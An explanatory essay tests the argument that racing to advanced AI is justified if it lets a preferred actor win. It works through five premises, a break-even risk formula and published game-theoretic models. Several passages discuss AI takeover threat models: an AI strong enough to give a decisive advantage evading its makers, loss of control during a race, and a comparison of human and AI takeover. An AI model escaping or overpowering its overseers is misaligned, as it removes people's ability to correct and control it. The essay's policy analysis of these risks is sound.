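# Which actor reaches advanced AI first as a reason to race

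## The argument and its premises

Governments and companies that build artificial intelligence often defend their speed by arguing that if they hold back, a worse rival will reach advanced AI first. The rival may be a foreign state or a competing company. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who make this argument can accept that haste is dangerous, but they claim that losing the race would be worse.

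By the autumn of 2026, this had become a stock answer in Washington. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. The next day, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also thought winning would help deal with the risks. In July, he had been slightly more cautious, saying that whoever won the race was "probably going to win, period", according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026).

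Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling a Breitbart News event in Washington that September, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes the remark in order to reject it. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he had made much the same point in June. The argument has supporters in both parties. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat whom Elgan also quotes, fears that a China that leaps ahead would strengthen its weapons, step up cyberattacks on American industry and threaten the US economy.

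Company heads tend to speak of democracies and authoritarian governments, whereas politicians speak of countries. Altman has argued since 2024 that either the United States and its allies will build the technology and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to entrench themselves. Stan traces the history of this argument in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (2026). Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) holds that democracies "must lead" because the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rules out a halt, partly because he holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

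### Five premises

The full argument has five premises. In them, racing means developing AI faster than one would if no rival could get there first, and accepting that this leaves less time for safety work.

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever we do.
2. Being first brings lasting control or influence.
3. The future is better if the preferred actor is first.
4. Racing makes it more likely that the preferred actor is first.
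5. The gain from a better winner outweighs the risk that racing adds.

Trump's slogan amounts to only premise 2, and Bessent's remark adds premise 3. Neither bears on whether the prize is worth the added danger, apart from Trump's suggestion that winning would reduce that danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the case for a grave danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, is harsher and likens Anthropic's beliefs on the subject to religious doctrine.

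Premise 5 compares a gain with a risk. The risk, r, is the probability of a catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control of advanced AI, through extinction or disempowerment. The gain is the difference in value between success by A, the preferred winner (the state, company or alliance that people think it would be better to have first), and success by B, the rival. If A's success is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, then B's success without catastrophe is worth some number v, and the value gap is 1 − v. If v is 0.9, it matters little who wins, but if v is 0.1, a future under B is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Bessent's "nothing else matters", read literally, puts v at about zero, so that a world under Chinese leadership with everyone alive and well would be worth no more than an empty one. Bessent probably didn't mean this. But a premise that sounds like common sense in a speech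 can assume a very large value gap without stating it, and the size of that gap determines the break-even point, which is the most added risk that a better winner would justify.

Premise 2 uses three terms. A lead is the time by which one actor is ahead of another in AI capability. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overrule every rival for good. Lock-in occurs when advanced AI makes something, such as one group's rule or values, permanent or nearly so. A decisive advantage and lock-in can each exist without the other. A government with a decisive advantage could hand its power back, which would prevent lock-in. Several repressive states could each make their own rule permanent without any of them dominating the rest. Anthropic's paper describes one way this might happen: repression has so far been limited by the number and loyalty of its human enforcers, and powerful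 AI may remove the need for them.

People who use the argument hold stronger or weaker versions of premise 2. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. The company expects a continuing contest over the rules and norms of a world with AI. Coons's fears require an even weaker version, since a rival with a lead of a year or two could do a good deal of damage with cyberattacks. These weaker versions are easier to believe than Trump's, but they justify less risk because the gain from being first is smaller.

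### Where the premises conflict

Strengthening one premise often fails to strengthen the argument, because it can weaken another. The clearest case is the power of the technology. For being first to settle everything, advanced AI would have to out-plan governments, break into their computers, or run an economy and an army better than they can. An AI with those abilities would also be well placed to evade the people in charge of it. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and every other source of national power. Taking premise 2 to its limit therefore also raises r, which makes premise 5 harder to defend. If control fails, premise 3 fails too, because it then matters little which country built the AI.

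The premises that AI will give an actor a decisive advantage and that the actor will be able to control it are in tension, but they could both be true. An actor might gain a decisive advantage from AI that is only moderately capable but runs in millions of copies, or methods of control might keep up as capability grows. A defender of the argument can hold either view but has to give reasons for it. Claiming that AI will be enormously powerful isn't enough, because that also supports the objection that the actor would be unable to control it.

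The premise that advanced AI is inevitable is hard to reconcile with the premise that being first brings lasting control. If advanced AI is coming soon because many actors have the talent and the chips, others will build it within months of the winner, and being first brings lasting control only if those months are enough to secure it. Elgan adds that American advances reach China quickly through open models, theft, hiring and "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of a better one). If so, an American sprint speeds up both countries' programmes, which also weakens premise 4.

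Preferring A for its caution creates a further difficulty, because racing by definition reduces an actor's safety competence. Safety competence is the ability and willingness to keep its AI under control. Anthropic's own paper describes how, in a neck-and-neck competition, firms feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic proposes to widen the gap by holding the rival back, chiefly through tighter controls on chip exports, and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. Holding a rival back is not racing, so one can believe that A should be first and still deny that A should go faster.

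Finally, both sides can use premise 3. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quotes the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who thinks Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others. If Chinese officials fear an American victory as much as Bessent fears a Chinese one, faster work in one country will bring faster work in the other. Both countries then face the extra risk, and the order in which they reach advanced AI may hardly change.

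### Three standards of success

Whether the preferred actor's victory is better depends on what counts as success. The survival standard requires only that humanity avoid catastrophe in the transition to advanced AI, whoever is in control. Under the value standard, success also depends on how good the resulting future is. The legitimacy standard also requires that those in control hold power by a right that the people subject to that power could accept.

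Suppose a repressive state builds advanced AI first and builds it safely. The AI never escapes its makers' control, cures diseases and makes most people rich, but it also reads every message, and no one will ever vote the government out. This outcome is a complete success by the survival standard, and an American who raced against that state and raised the risk of catastrophe acted foolishly. It is a partial success by the value standard, because people live long and comfortable lives without freedom. How much that is worth is a matter of judgement, which v expresses as a number. The outcome is a failure by the legitimacy standard, even if the rulers turn out to be kind, because nobody under them had any say in the matter.

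The choice of standard changes what premise 3 is about. Someone who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer a democracy as such. They would want the developer with the most safety competence to win, and which developer that is is a factual question. The legitimacy standard can count against even actors with excellent intentions. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technology without the consent of the people. (Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans.) This objection applies equally to careful and careless companies.

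### Who the preferred winner is

Versions of the argument differ widely over which actor should reach advanced AI first. The most common version favors a democracy or an alliance of democracies, mostly because democracies have elections, courts and a free press. It therefore assumes that these institutions will still constrain a government once it has advanced AI. ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. People who favor a democracy for its checks and balances could not use that view to support their preference.

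In another version of the argument, a safety-focused company should get there first because it is supposedly competent and careful. This version appeals to people who hold the survival standard, and it applies as easily to a race between American companies as to one between America and China. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, although Amodei denies that its strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

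In the last version, the preferred actor is whoever holds a particular value system. A person might want the first advanced AI to come from people who give weight to animal suffering or to future generations, or who share a religious faith. Nationality and laboratory practice then matter only so far as they affect the values of the AI and of the people who direct it. This version depends heavily on lock-in, because it would matter much less whose values came first if later generations could easily revise the outcome.

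All of these differ from racing for profit, for prestige or to bring cures sooner. If the rival were just as good as the preferred winner, the value gap would be zero, and the argument about who wins would give no reason to race. A company seeking profit or a government seeking prestige would still race just as hard. Someone racing for cures cares when advanced AI arrives, not who builds it, and should be glad if a rival gets there earlier. This motive is serious; Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a father who died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. But racing for cures needs its own defence, which would have to weigh earlier cures against the risk of losing everything.

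The AI companies that make this argument have mixed motives. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the heads of the companies acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic while they race to make it more powerful. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, while warning about the pace, is preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a market of $30 trillion. The companies' enthusiasm for the argument about rivals is therefore poor evidence that it is true, although their motives don't make it false.

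### Whether someone will build it anyway

Premise 1 conflates the claim that no single actor can prevent advanced AI by stopping with the claim that nothing anybody does could prevent or much delay it. The first claim is plausible. Several American companies are working at the frontier, Chinese laboratories are not far behind them, and Anthropic expects what it calls transformative AI by 2028. If one company closed tomorrow, its staff and customers would move to the others.

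The stronger claim does not follow. Each racer treats the others' behavior as fixed, but the others are making the same calculation about it. Suppose that the United States and China would each rather hold back than race if the other also holds back, but would each rather race than be the only one to hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both race and one in which neither does. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. An observer who sees both racing and calls advanced AI inevitable may be right that it will arrive but wrong about the cause, which is the racers' own combined choices.

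If each side would rather win than have both hold back, changing what each expects the other to do is not enough, and only an agreement they can verify and enforce would prevent a race. The belief that "whoever wins AI wins" pushes governments towards this preference because it makes winning attractive even when the rival has stopped.

The events of September 2026 fit the pattern of a self-fulfilling forecast. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but Trump rejected it because he saw AI as a contest with China, as Garekar recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said America would lose its edge under a moratorium. Qi also reports the view of Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, that no American company will really slow down and that each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. Later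 that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global cooperation at the United Nations, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Ma may be right about the companies' motives. Still, the obstacles to a slowdown in these exchanges were decisions and suspicions, which people can change, though with difficulty. Karpf, who holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, stresses that regulation helps determine which uses of a technology are profitable.

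Anthropic's figures also weaken the claim that China will reach advanced AI "whatever we do". The company says Chinese laboratories are close behind because of their talent, gaps in the export controls and distillation of American models. It cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If that is right, when China reaches advanced AI depends partly on what Americans sell, publish and fail to protect, and on how advanced the models available to copy are. Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls, which hamper its competitors, and Chinese chipmaking could improve faster than the company expects. But if American chips and models keep China in the race, then American choices affect when China arrives.

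The argument requires that the rival would reach advanced AI soon even if the leader slowed down, which is a narrower claim than that advanced AI is inevitable. This is probably true if the leader is one company among several. If the United States and its allies slowed down together, the rival could get there considerably later, and how much later depends partly on chips that these countries control.

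## How much added risk a better winner would justify

We can use arithmetic to test premise 5, the claim that the gain from a better winner outweighs the risk that racing adds. Let p be the chance that A, the preferred winner, reaches advanced AI first if it holds back, and p′ its chance if it races. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if A holds back, and r′ the risk if it races. As before, a catastrophe is worth 0, A's success is worth 1, and B's success is worth v.

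Suppose A holds back and no catastrophe happens. With probability p the future is worth 1, and with probability 1 − p it is worth v. The average is p + (1 − p)v, which equals v + p(1 − v). In words, the world gets v whoever wins, plus the value gap if A wins. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − r, and a catastrophe is worth nothing, so holding back is worth (1 − r)(v + p(1 − v)). The same steps with p′ and r′ give the value of racing. Racing is better only if

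(1 − r′)(v + p′(1 − v)) > (1 − r)(v + p(1 − v))

Rearranging gives a limit on the risk that racing may add:

r′ − r < (1 − r)(p′ − p)(1 − v) ÷ (v + p′(1 − v))

(The second form requires v + p′(1 − v) to be positive, which fails only if B's victory is very much worse than extinction.)

Suppose racing raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if A holds back. If v is 0.5, a future without catastrophe is worth 0.8 on average when A holds back and 0.9 when A races. With the 10% risk included, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Racing matches that when the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.72 ÷ 0.9, or 80%, so the highest tolerable r′ is 20%. The table shows this limit for other values of v, and its last column covers a race that raises A's chance to only 65%. All the numbers are illustrative.

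| v | B's success compared with A's | Highest tolerable r′ if racing raises A's chance to 80% | Highest tolerable r′ if racing raises it only to 65% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | just as good | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | slightly worse | about 11.8% | about 10.5% |
| 0.5 | half as good | 20% | about 12.7% |
| 0 | no better than catastrophe | 32.5% | about 16.9% |
| −0.5 | worse than catastrophe | about 48.6% | about 24.2% |

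The top row shows the survival standard with equally careful rivals. Anyone who holds that standard and thinks rivals are equally careful should accept no added risk, however much racing improves A's chances.

Further down the table, the tolerable addition to risk depends mostly on v and on how much racing improves A's chances. Lowering v from 0.9 to 0 raises the tolerable addition from under 2 percentage points to 22.5. If racing improves A's chance by 5 points instead of 20, the tolerable addition is only a quarter to two-fifths as large. If B responds by racing just as hard and A's chance stays at 60%, the tolerable addition is zero in every row. The starting risk, r, matters much less. With v at 0.5, lowering r from 10% to 1% raises the tolerable addition only from 10 points to 11.

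People rarely state a value for v, but their choices between gambles can reveal it. Someone who puts v at 0.5 is indifferent between safe rule by B for certain and a coin flip between safe rule by A and extinction. Most people would probably refuse that flip even if they disliked B a good deal. Bostrom (2026) remarks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. If v is 0, as in a literal reading of Bessent's remark, a 1% chance of an American-led future and a 99% chance of extinction would be better than a Chinese-led future in which everyone survives.

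### When a rival's victory is worse than extinction

Once v is negative, the tolerable risk climbs quickly. In the example, it is 70% at v = −1 and reaches 100% at v = −1.5, because a 60% chance of a future worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth −1.5 average out to zero, the same value as extinction. Racing is then better than holding back at any risk short of certain catastrophe. Below −1.5, even certain catastrophe is better than holding back. Below −4, the average future is worse than extinction even when A races, so someone with that view should prefer extinction to letting anyone win.

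A negative v is not absurd, though few people would follow the argument that far. A future could contain vast suffering that never ends, which writers on the subject call an s-risk. In the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* (x-risk is short for existential risk), one participant calls s-risks "massively worse than X-risks" and suspects that fear of them influences even people who say they care only about survival.

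Even a small chance that the rival creates such a world can outweigh a large chance of a future nearly as good as A's success. Suppose B's victory has a 95% chance of leading to a future worth 0.9 and a 5% chance of one worth −20. Its expected value is then about −0.15.

The same reasoning applies to A. If A's victory also had a 5% chance of leading to a future worth −20 and a 95% chance of one worth 1, its average value would be −0.05. A's victory would then be worse than extinction too, and there would be no case for helping A win. The argument needs evidence that the monstrous outcome is more likely under B than under A, not just that B might produce it. The participant who raised s-risks recognizes this difficulty, and thinks the point is mostly moot because an all-powerful US government would look bad too.

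Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a different reason v could be negative. It argues that a human who used AI to take over the world could plausibly be worse than an AI that took over, because future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. It concedes that training AI for economic output could make it less nice. If the argument is right, B's victory could be worse than some outcomes counted here as catastrophe, even if it is better than extinction. But the argument applies to a takeover by any person or small group, including one from A's side.

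### Why the far future doesn't settle the matter

The size of the future doesn't change how much added risk a better winner would justify, though people who care about future generations sometimes cite it as a reason to race and sometimes as a reason not to. If trillions of people could live after us, extinction would prevent trillions of lives, and permanent rule by a bad government would make trillions of lives worse. A larger future multiplies the value of every outcome by the same number, so the break-even point stays the same. With v at 0.5, the highest tolerable r′ in the example is 20% whether the future lasts a century or a billion years.

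The length of the future does matter if B's rule would end. Suppose B's rule would last 100 years and be worthless, after which the world would be as good as if A had won. Over a future of 200 years, v is 0.5. Over 10,000 years it is 0.99, and the tolerable added risk falls to about 0.2 percentage points. The value gap stays large over a long future only if B's rule is locked in, so someone who takes the long view should worry much less about a temporary tyranny than about extinction, which is permanent.

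Lock-in is also uncertain, and v should reflect that. If there is a 20% chance that B's rule would be permanent and worthless, and B's victory would otherwise make no lasting difference, v is 0.8. The highest tolerable r′ is then about 13.8%, compared with 32.5% for someone who is certain that B's rule would be permanent and worthless.

Even a permanent regime could change. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* points out that the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP's) persecution of minorities this century, though tragic, would weigh little against trillions of future lives. It adds that rulers whom nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police thought, though people under them would still be unfree. Such rulers might also use their security to do worse things. The value of v depends on what B would do with the far future, and B's present record is only indirect evidence of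 that.

### The weights that published authors use

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs each state C. W runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes all. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C converts them to the scale used here, on which a safe loss is worth v = 1 − W/(1 + C). If the winner takes all, v is 0.5 when a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, and 0.9 when it is nine times as bad. Since C is a cost and W is never above 1, v can't be negative in this model.

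In the model, a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. The figures here assume two equally capable states and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' charts. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82% and the overall risk from zero to about 12%. Pausing is then better if v is above about 0.61. If the rival races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 18% but lowers the overall risk only from 15% to about 12%, because the racing rival will probably win. Pausing is then better only if v is above about 0.9. If v is between these two thresholds, a state should pause when its rival pauses and race when its rival races.

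In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Tan assumes that a race is already under way, that the rival will deploy its AI if A waits, and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe harms both actors equally, whoever causes it, so A faces the same risk whether it deploys or waits, and the risk cancels out. The break-even rule gives the same result when r′ equals r, since racing is then better whenever it improves A's chances and v is below 1. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting cases, where rational actors deploy even though they expect a loss overall. A planner who cared about both actors would wait longer before deploying.

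Roussel and Tan disagree about whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely. If A's haste only changes who causes the catastrophe, A has no safety reason to hold back. If A's haste makes a catastrophe more likely, by reducing A's testing or pushing B to hurry, the limits in the table apply. Tan's assumption is strongest for two laboratories weeks apart, each with a finished system. It is weaker for countries still years from advanced AI, because they have time to respond to each other.

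*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on safeguards built into AI chips, uses a model in which a state regards defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war or disempowerment by AI, so v is 0. The paper describes this as probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. It adds that a higher, more realistic v could make racing more tempting, because the alternative to racing in its model is an agreement that protects both sides from defeat. When defeat is less terrible, breaking the agreement and losing is less terrible too. In the break-even rule, by contrast, B may win even if A holds back, so a higher v makes holding back more attractive.

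The most striking published figures concern how much extinction risk is worth accepting to get advanced AI, not how much added risk a better winner would justify. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and kept death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so x can be as high as about 97%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction from transformative AI only if it were below 0.28%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish actors should accept more.

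None of these three figures measures how much risk a better winner would justify. Bostrom compares building superintelligence with never building it, counts only the interests of people alive today, and leaves out who builds it. If B's AI would also cure ageing and B would share the cure, v is close to 1 by Bostrom's measure, and even someone who would accept a 97% risk rather than never build superintelligence has almost no reason to take extra risks to beat B.

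Bostrom's approach can be used to estimate how much added risk a faster arrival would justify. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes about AI risk, thinks that rate is too high and uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If racing brought safe superintelligence two years sooner and it ended nearly all deaths, the lives saved would offset about 5 percentage points of added risk at Bostrom's rate and 1.5 at Carlsmith's. That benefit would be the same whoever won. The calculation also excludes future generations, which Carlsmith considers a glaring moral omission.

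Direct comparisons of a bad winner with a catastrophe are harder to find, and they usually don't include a number. Carlsmith argues that advocates of slowing down have been too reluctant to admit that they may be trading one danger for another, and doubts that they can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism, but declines to rank it against loss of control. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant tentatively attributes two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a greater risk of AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse far future if no takeover happens. This is closer to an estimate, but nobody gives the size of the total harm. It could be 1% of the value of the future or 80%, and v depends on that total. Another participant has seen the same people give different reasons for fearing a Chinese victory at different times, apparently choosing whichever would persuade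 their listener.

### Where the rule is too simple

The rule assumes that one actor wins and the race then ends. Roussel and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation of their model, since the loser might go on to build superintelligence too. In that case, A's victory doesn't remove the danger from B. If the two projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%. If several actors end up sharing control, p is better read as A's share of influence. Racing might increase that share by only a few points, which would reduce the tolerable risk.

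Outcomes also vary in degree. Averaging accounts for most of this variation, because v can be the average value of all the futures that might follow B's victory. Some catastrophes may be better than extinction. Suppose that losing control of AI leaves people alive and comfortable but powerless, in a world worth 0.2. With v at 0.5, the highest tolerable r′ in the example rises from 20% to about 23%. Averages fit the legitimacy standard badly, because someone who thinks no one may rule without consent won't necessarily accept such rule in exchange for a lower risk.

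The rule also treats the risk as the same whoever wins. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush anyway, getting there first both improves the odds of survival and brings a world you prefer. If the rival won't rush, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. Carlsmith supposes that the world order after a slower transition would be somewhere between your own and the rival's. If its value is halfway between the two, rushing is better only when v is below about 0.11, meaning the rival's world is worth less than about a ninth of yours.

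Finally, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% partly on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. No one can determine from estimates this far apart whether r is 10% or 12%. The rule depends far more on how much risk racing adds, which will also be a guess but may be easier to judge from the tests a developer would skip or the months it would save. Suppose a well-informed person thinks racing would add between 1 and 15 points, and 8 on average. In the example, 8 points is far above the limit if v is 0.9 and well below it if v is 0. If v is 0.5, the limit is 10 points, so a modest increase in the guess would reverse the answer.

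## Whether being first brings lasting control

The idea of a decisive advantage goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", as Mateusz notes in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Bostrom had in mind a single project getting far ahead of all others. Later writers applied the idea to countries.

The usual route to such an advantage starts with AI that does AI research. The project with the best AI speeds up its own research the most, so its lead grows until it can build weapons or wealth that nobody can match.

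Suppose A is six months ahead of B, and AI capability doubles every six months on some measure. A's AI is then twice as good as B's. If AI researchers speed up progress until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes A's AI 64 times as good. B will still reach A's present level in six months, but until then it faces a far stronger AI. If progress later slows, the gap shrinks again. Faster research therefore gives A a period of great power, but to stay ahead for good, A has to use that period to hold B back or have some lasting source of faster progress, such as more chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey, quotes the stronger claim that beyond a certain point a leader can keep or extend its advantage indefinitely.

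Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known case for a decisive advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He draws an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He also expects robot factories to produce enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors.

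Aschenbrenner also thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves fast enough. The Gulf War comparison doesn't support this, because even at ten years of progress per year, a six-month lead is worth only five years of ordinary military progress, well short of the coalition's advantage. The claim rests instead on the jump from roughly human-level AI to much better AI, which might disable an enemy's forces by hacking before factories had changed their output. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a look back at his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. That is some reason to trust the early steps in his route to lasting control more than the final ones, where governments have to act.

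Soon after Bostrom's book appeared, Katja Grace objected in the online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) that until an AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, most of its progress comes from the rest of the world, which is presumably improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest part of world output. He allowed for an exception if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, in which case a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Budgets have grown since then. American AI companies together attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and would need to become about 100 times as productive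 to reach the output in Christiano's example.

Kokotajlo (2019) sums up the opposing view: progress is continuous, trade and theft spread it, and coalitions form against the leader. But a lead can compound without a sudden jump. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to use its chips well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that a small American lead could grow much larger. So far, leaks have offset much of this effect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that America's far greater computing power and investment haven't produced a durable gap in capability.

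### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if military capability rose suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and if the AI could also defeat nuclear deterrence. They conclude that a racing state would have to survive three dangers in turn: war, loss of control of its AI, and the end of its own democracy.

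War becomes likely because a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. They see only three ways the United States could avoid this danger. The first is that its rivals don't grasp the importance of superintelligence, in which case they wouldn't be racing either. The second is that the project stays secret, but data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers would give it away. The third is that the rivals expect to win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the AI, but it would also give them more reason to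 attack.

This list leaves out a rival that understands the danger but doesn't attack, perhaps because it expects an attack to fail or to start a nuclear war. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans build the technology first and then putting it to better use. Bombing American laboratories would destroy what it hoped to copy. But a government would follow this strategy only if it thought it could survive coming second, so it must doubt that the leader's advantage is decisive. Aschenbrenner shares the worry about war and expects strong incentives to strike first. Once America was clearly going to win, he would offer China a deal, promising to share the benefits and not to interfere in Chinese affairs. China would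 have to trust that promise because it couldn't enforce it.

An AI that could defeat every foreign army could, almost by definition, defeat its owner's army too, so losing control of it would be disastrous. Katzke and Futerman also think loss of control becomes more likely, because a sudden leap leaves little time to develop methods of control and a race draws resources away from that work. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

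This second part is weaker if a country can pull ahead slowly. A footnote gives two reasons to doubt that it can: the losing states would see defeat coming and intervene, and gradual gains would spread across borders. Tight controls on chips, which Anthropic recommends, might stop some of that spread, but the controls would also give China years of warning that it was going to lose, which increases the danger of war.

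The threat to democracy comes from the few people who would control the AI. If it gave the United States a decisive advantage over China, it would also give those people a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, making a coup far easier. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that treats speed as imperative, concedes that existing checks and balances weren't designed for such power. It calls for safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the AI unchecked. This danger follows less strictly from the racers' assumptions than the other two dangers do, because a country could divide control among several institutions. But it would have to do so before the AI was ready, and that would be hard to do well in a secret, hurried project.

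Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one-ninth, so even weak verification could be enough to justify it.

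That encouraging result depends on giving racing alone a value of only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival wouldn't race, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Katzke and Futerman chose a low value because of the three dangers. Someone who thinks America would probably keep control of its AI and remain a democracy would choose a higher one, and might reject their conclusion while accepting most of their reasoning.

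### A large advantage that falls short of decisive

A supporter of racing could try to avoid this problem by arguing that being first may bring a large advantage, but not one that would let the winner overrule everyone. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, an escaped AI would be easier to stop, and a president would find it harder to use the AI against the country. But the smaller advantage would also make winning less valuable.

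Mateusz asks what the United States would do with a lead in advanced AI before China caught up. It could attack, but it didn't launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it had similar reasons to stop a weaker rival from catching up. Its wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq suggest that a much stronger country can fail to impose the government it wants.

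The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which did not give the United States lasting control. One participant in the 2014 reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities during those years. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany.

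Mateusz is too quick to call a lead pointless if nobody will use it to attack. A lead could also deter an invasion or help to win a safety agreement. The influence it brings can outlast the lead itself, just as Britain and France still have the Security Council vetoes they obtained in 1945, when they were more powerful. This is a reasonable version of premise 2, but lasting influence is worth much less than control of the future.

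Even if being first would bring only a temporary advantage, the risk of war may not fall accordingly, because that risk depends on what rivals believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is deeply uncertain whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, but warns that foreign governments may fear one anyway. To China, as Bauschard puts it, an overwhelming American lead could look like a closing window. The United States could therefore face the risk of war that comes with a decisive advantage but gain only a temporary one.

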